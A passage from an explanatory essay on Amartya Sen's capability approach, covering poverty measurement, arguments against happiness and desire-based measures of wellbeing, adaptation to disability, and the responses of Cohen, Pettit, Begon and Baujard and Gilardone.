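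The argument does not depend on shame. Sen says that where most families own cars, public transport may be poor, so a family without a car may be unable to make journeys that a carless family in a poorer country makes by bus. The family in the richer country could have a higher income but less mobility. Similarly, when most households have refrigerators and freezers, food shops may change in ways that make it hard to manage without them.

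Whether a capability looks absolute depends partly on how one describes it. Being able to reach the shops is the same ability everywhere, but being able to travel as fast as other people is relative by definition. Sen's claim holds for abilities like reaching the shops, and he has to show in each case that these are the ones that matter. He can easily show this for the carless family, because it cannot get where it needs to go.

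The distinction also affects how to count the poor. Suppose that in a town of ten people anyone with less than £100 a week cannot keep a car and is therefore stranded. One person has £50, another has £104 and the rest have more. If the council moves £5 from the second person to the first, their incomes become £55 and £99. On a purely relative view poverty must have fallen, because money has gone from a richer person to a poorer one. Sen's own index, published in 1976, is

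*P* = *H*[*I* + (1 − *I*)*G*],

where *H* is the share of people who are poor, *I* is their average shortfall as a fraction of the poverty line, and *G* is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, applied to incomes among the poor. The transfer raises *P* from 0.050 to 0.068. Sen defends results of this kind, which he says are rare, on the ground that crossing the line matters in itself. The second person has lost £5 and, with it, the ability to get about.

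## The argument against measuring by happiness, and whether ability is the right alternative

A happiness survey might detect a disadvantage that income statistics miss. Ben may have as much money as Asha, but if he hates being unable to reach the shops, his answers will probably be gloomier than hers. Sen therefore needs a different argument against measuring wellbeing by happiness than the one he uses against income. He argues that happiness is a reaction to what people can do, and that someone can be happy even when they lack the ability to do those things.

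In 1982 Sen added a second example to that of the cheerful man who cannot move around. A grumbling rich man may be less happy than a contented peasant. If we measured standard of living by happiness, we would have to rank the peasant above the rich man, which Sen thinks nobody would do.

A defender of happiness can accept all of this. "Standard of living" ordinarily refers to a person's material conditions and what they make possible, and few people think a sunny temperament raises it. The defender claims that the peasant's life goes better for him than the rich man's does, which is consistent with the lecture because its conclusion concerns only the standard of living.

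Sen needs a further premise to show that happiness is the wrong measure of wellbeing, namely that how well someone's life goes depends partly on what he does and is, apart from how he feels about it. Clark reports that Sen holds this view, and it is plausible. The cheerful man's friends might want him to be able to move around even if they knew that it would make him no happier. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, would answer that they want this out of habit, because being able to move around usually does make people happier, and the bicycle example cannot settle who is right.

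Another way to complete the argument is to make it about what people owe one another. The philosopher G. A. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, writes that a person should not lose his claim to compensation because he has learned to smile courageously in adversity. One could think the cheerful man has an excellent life and still think the council should build him a ramp. This claim is easier to accept than the one about wellbeing, but it does not make happiness a smaller part of a good life.

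### Do people get used to hardship?

The cheerful man may have been born cheerful. But hardship may also change what people hope for, which is more worrying. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may stop wanting what they cannot get, and then report more satisfaction than their circumstances seem to justify. If so, a government that relied on happiness surveys would give the least attention to the people who had lowered their hopes the most.

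In *Commodities and Capabilities*, Sen supported this argument with a 1944 survey from Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows. Widows were notably deprived, and Sen suspected that they had learned not to complain. These answers concern health, so they support his point about happiness only indirectly.

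Researchers have looked for adaptation more directly among people who become disabled. For *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the accident victims rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average, against 3.82 for a comparison group of 22. That gap of nearly a whole point is not small, though later writers often cited the study as evidence that people adapt almost completely. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so they could not observe anyone adapting.

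Surveys that question the same people year after year are better suited to this. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), Richard Lucas followed 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain who became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little in the following years. In *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2008), Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found more recovery in British data, estimating that people regained about half of the loss after a moderate disability and about 30% after a severe one.

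Both results count against the claim that happiness surveys cannot detect disability. But if Oswald and Powdthavee are right, the measured loss will shrink over the years even if the person can do no more than before. Whether that is a flaw in the measure depends on why people's reported satisfaction recovers. Some may have lowered their hopes, as Sen fears. Others may have become skilled with a wheelchair or found new things worth doing, in which case their lives have improved. A life satisfaction score cannot distinguish these explanations, so the partial recovery alone does not show that people are mistaken about how well they are doing.

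Adaptation is a problem for the capability approach too. Somebody has to decide which functionings matter, and if researchers ask poor people, the answers may reflect lowered hopes. Clark tried to check for this in his South African survey by asking open questions before closed ones and looking for inconsistencies. He found little sign of distortion, and thought the struggle against apartheid had given people clear views about what they were entitled to value.

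### Measuring by desires

Many economists and philosophers who favour utility mean the satisfaction of desires, which Cohen distinguishes from a feeling. A person's preference is satisfied if the state of the world he prefers obtains, "whether or not he knows that it does". Suppose Sen's cheerful man wants to walk by the sea. Enjoying rainbows does not satisfy that desire. If he recovered the use of his legs, the walk would satisfy it, whether or not he enjoyed it.

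As it stands, Sen's complaint that utility measures only a mental reaction therefore does not apply to the desire theory. When Cohen restates the complaint, he has to stretch "mental reaction" to cover what a person values as well as what he experiences. The objection then becomes that a desire theorist counts the walk only because the man wants it, which is true, but a desire theorist would not see that as a problem.

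Adaptation is a stronger objection, because people can satisfy more of their desires by coming to want less. In *Capability and Freedom* (2001), Philip Pettit, a philosopher who defends Sen, gives the example of a prisoner who comes to prefer life in prison. He uses it to show that nobody becomes free just by changing his preferences. The example is equally a problem for a desire theory of wellbeing, which implies that the prisoner is better off although he is still in the same cell.

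A desire theorist can avoid Sen's objection by counting only what people would want if they were well informed and had not resigned themselves to their circumstances. According to Clark, Sen recognises that some theories of this kind resemble his own. However, they are difficult to use, because no survey can record what the prisoner would have wanted without the years in prison, and anyone who tries to work it out will probably rely on a view about what is worth wanting.

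### Enjoyment as part of what people do and are

Sen thinks happiness matters. In passages Clark quotes, he calls being happy a "momentous functioning" and accepts that excitement and stimulation also contribute to wellbeing. Clark complains that Sen then makes little use of this. In the bicycle example, pleasure comes at the end as a by-product of moving about, and Sen doesn't discuss what it adds to the rider's life.

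The 157 people in Clark's 1998 survey gave enjoyment much more weight. They rated it well above other reasons for drinking Coca-Cola and similar drinks, and said watching sport mattered to them for its excitement. Clark visited several shacks that contained a colour television or a hi-fi but little good furniture. People told him that television helped them relax and took their minds off their worries, and many also valued what it taught them, though an official with a list of basic needs might think the owners had wasted their money.

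A related difficulty is that cyclists may want cars because the ride to work is exhausting. Clark suggests giving functionings that make life worse a negative weight. A labourer who cycles twenty kilometres to a job would then get credit for reaching it and lose some for arriving worn out.

Clark also points out that enjoyment helps people do things. Someone who likes riding will probably ride more, and someone with severe depression may not get out of bed. Pleasure can therefore come before the functioning as well as after it, which does not fit a sequence that runs only from goods to utility.

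He concludes that the stages overlap more than Sen implies, but that the capability approach can absorb the overlap. Happiness, pride and peace of mind can all count as functionings alongside health and mobility, whereas a theory that reduces wellbeing to happiness can count health only for the happiness it brings. This is a real advantage of the capability approach, but once happiness is one functioning among others, someone has to decide how much it counts. An assessor who gave it nearly all the weight would rank the contented peasant above the grumbling rich man, just as a hedonist would, and Sen's model allows this. We can't get the right weight from the survey either. It is good evidence that people value enjoyment for itself, but the respondents valued other things as well.

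### Cohen's midfare

Cohen agreed with Sen that measures of goods and measures of utility both leave out something important. With food, for example, they leave out how well nourished a person is, which differs from both the amount of food and the pleasure of eating it. But he thought Sen was wrong to call what was missing "capability". In Cohen's view, Sen had used the word for both what people are able to do with goods and what goods do for people.

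Cohen later called the wider category "midfare", because it lies between goods and welfare. Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, explains that it includes people's opportunities, what they achieve by using them, and benefits they receive without doing anything. A baby becomes well nourished because somebody feeds it, and its parents do not feed it only to give it pleasure. An adult may get nourishment from a drip, or stay healthy because there is no malaria where she lives.

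A bicycle can benefit someone in a way that is neither a feeling nor an exercise of her own ability. A toddler carried to nursery in a child seat on her father's bicycle benefits from it, though she could not pedal it herself. Such benefits are easy to overlook in the bicycle example because a bicycle does very little for an owner who cannot or does not ride it.

Cohen accused Sen of having an "athletic" picture of wellbeing, in which people benefit only from what they achieve by their own efforts. Sen replied that he had never intended this, since other people's actions can greatly increase someone's freedom. Pettit quotes Sen's example of police preventing street crime, which makes a person who does not want to be mugged freer to live as he likes, even though he has done nothing himself.

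Pettit turns this reply into a theory. On his account, a person is free in some matter if what happens depends on his preference, whether or not he makes a choice at the time. If doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because they know he would refuse it, his preference decides the outcome even though he does nothing. For the patient to be free, the doctors must also be ready to give the treatment if his preference is different, and their compliance must not be a favour they could withdraw at will.

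Pettit explains the last condition with an imaginary oil-rich ruler who spends his fortune on his poor subjects. He gives them food, excellent teachers and subsidised helicopters, and flies the seriously ill to the best hospitals abroad. The people do very well, but only as long as he chooses to pay. In a second version, they have to flatter him and his family to keep the benefits coming. Pettit thinks these people function well but lack the capability to do so, and that this is a serious loss.

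Pettit is right that depending on a ruler's whim is bad for people. But he accepts that the ruler's generosity makes them much better off. The improvement must be in something other than capability as he defines it, which supports Cohen's point that capability is only part of what matters. Pettit's theory also works better for the unconscious patient than for the baby. The doctors could follow the patient's settled views, but a newborn has no opinion about nutrition, and milk would be good for it in any case.

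Begon instead accepts the athletic reading. She agrees with Cohen that benefits people receive passively can make their lives go better, but she treats capability as a goal for governments, not a complete account of wellbeing. In her view, a government should give people control over their lives because it should respect them as able to make their own decisions, even if deciding for them could sometimes make them better off.

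This leads Begon to disagree with Sen about disability. Sen describes a disabled woman who can leave her house whenever she likes because volunteers always help her, and another who can do so because she has servants who must obey her. He counts both as having the capability. Begon thinks the first woman's position is too insecure to be a goal for governments, since the volunteers may lose interest and she may have to keep them friendly.

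Malaria is a harder case for Begon, because no individual can control whether there are mosquitoes in the district. She proposes that the people affected should decide democratically whether to eradicate the disease. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti, whom Begon quotes, finds it implausible that we should ensure control over malaria rather than its absence. Begon answers that a government that imposes even a beneficial policy without consultation fails to respect the people it affects. That may be a good reason to consult them, but a villager who no longer catches malaria has benefited even if nobody consulted her.

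Begon thus defends capability as an aim of policy by giving up the claim that it measures everything good in a person's life. Cohen's wider category is better for measuring wellbeing, especially that of infants and people too ill to act for themselves. A programme that feeds babies should be judged by whether they are well nourished. The choice of category matters much less for an adult with a bicycle, because being able to ride is most of what the bicycle offers.

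### Fasting and starving

Sen has another reason to care about ability, which does not depend on how people obtain their benefits. A rich person who fasts and a poor person who starves may be equally undernourished, but only the rich person is able to eat. If we looked only at their nutrition, we would have to judge them equally badly off.

Sen used this contrast to argue that Cohen's category of midfare could not distinguish the two people. Begon considers the criticism uncharitable, because midfare includes opportunities as well as achievements. Cohen can say that the two have the same nutrition but different opportunities to eat. The contrast is therefore a good reason to count options, but not to count only options.

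It is less clear that options are valuable in themselves. The rich person may be fasting for her religion or in protest, and so achieving something that the starving person is not. Sen allowed for this by suggesting that fasting, which means going without food when one could have eaten, is itself a functioning. The two people then differ in what they achieve as well as in what they could achieve. But an assessor would still need to know what options a person had to tell whether she was fasting.

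The contrast also shows why a government might aim at capability even if wellbeing includes more than capability. It can make sure everyone has access to food without forcing the person who is fasting to eat. As Pettit admits, some people who could eat or see a doctor will not, and they will be worse off than if somebody had made them.

### Did Sen mean capability to be the measure?

In *Sen is not a capability theorist*, Baujard and Gilardone (2015) deny that Sen wanted to replace utility with capability as the one correct measure, though much of this debate assumes he did. The title comes from a filmed conversation in which Sen thumped the table and exclaimed, "I'm not a capability theorist!"

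The economists Antoinette Baujard and Muriel Gilardone say that a capability theory of justice would need a definition of each person's advantage in terms of capabilities, and a rule for combining everyone's advantage into a judgement about society. Utilitarians have both, since they measure each person's utility and add up the results. Sen has always declined to provide a definitive list of capabilities or a rule for combining them. Many commentators regard these as gaps he should have filled, but Baujard and Gilardone think he left them open on principle.

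Baujard and Gilardone argue that Sen introduced capability as a step in his case against judging societies by utility alone, to show that other information mattered. He also wanted to treat people as agents who decide for themselves what to value, and who may have goals beyond their own wellbeing. An authority that chose the right measure for them, even if it chose capability, would take that decision away from them. Baujard and Gilardone therefore place public reasoning, in which people discuss together what should count, at the centre of Sen's theory of justice.

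This fits the modest claim Sen made for capability in 1982, but fits other parts of his work less well. In the same lecture he calls the case for focusing on capability "quite strong", and in 1979 he had proposed that egalitarians should equalise basic capabilities. He may have wanted to use the idea of capability for more than discrediting utility, even if he never meant it to be a complete theory of justice.

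If Baujard and Gilardone are right, Cohen's objection matters less to Sen's theory of justice, because the theory doesn't require capability to cover every benefit. But anyone comparing Asha with Ben still needs to know what to count. On Baujard and Gilardone's reading, people should decide that through public discussion, and they might choose something other than capability, even happiness, after hearing Sen's argument about the cheerful man.
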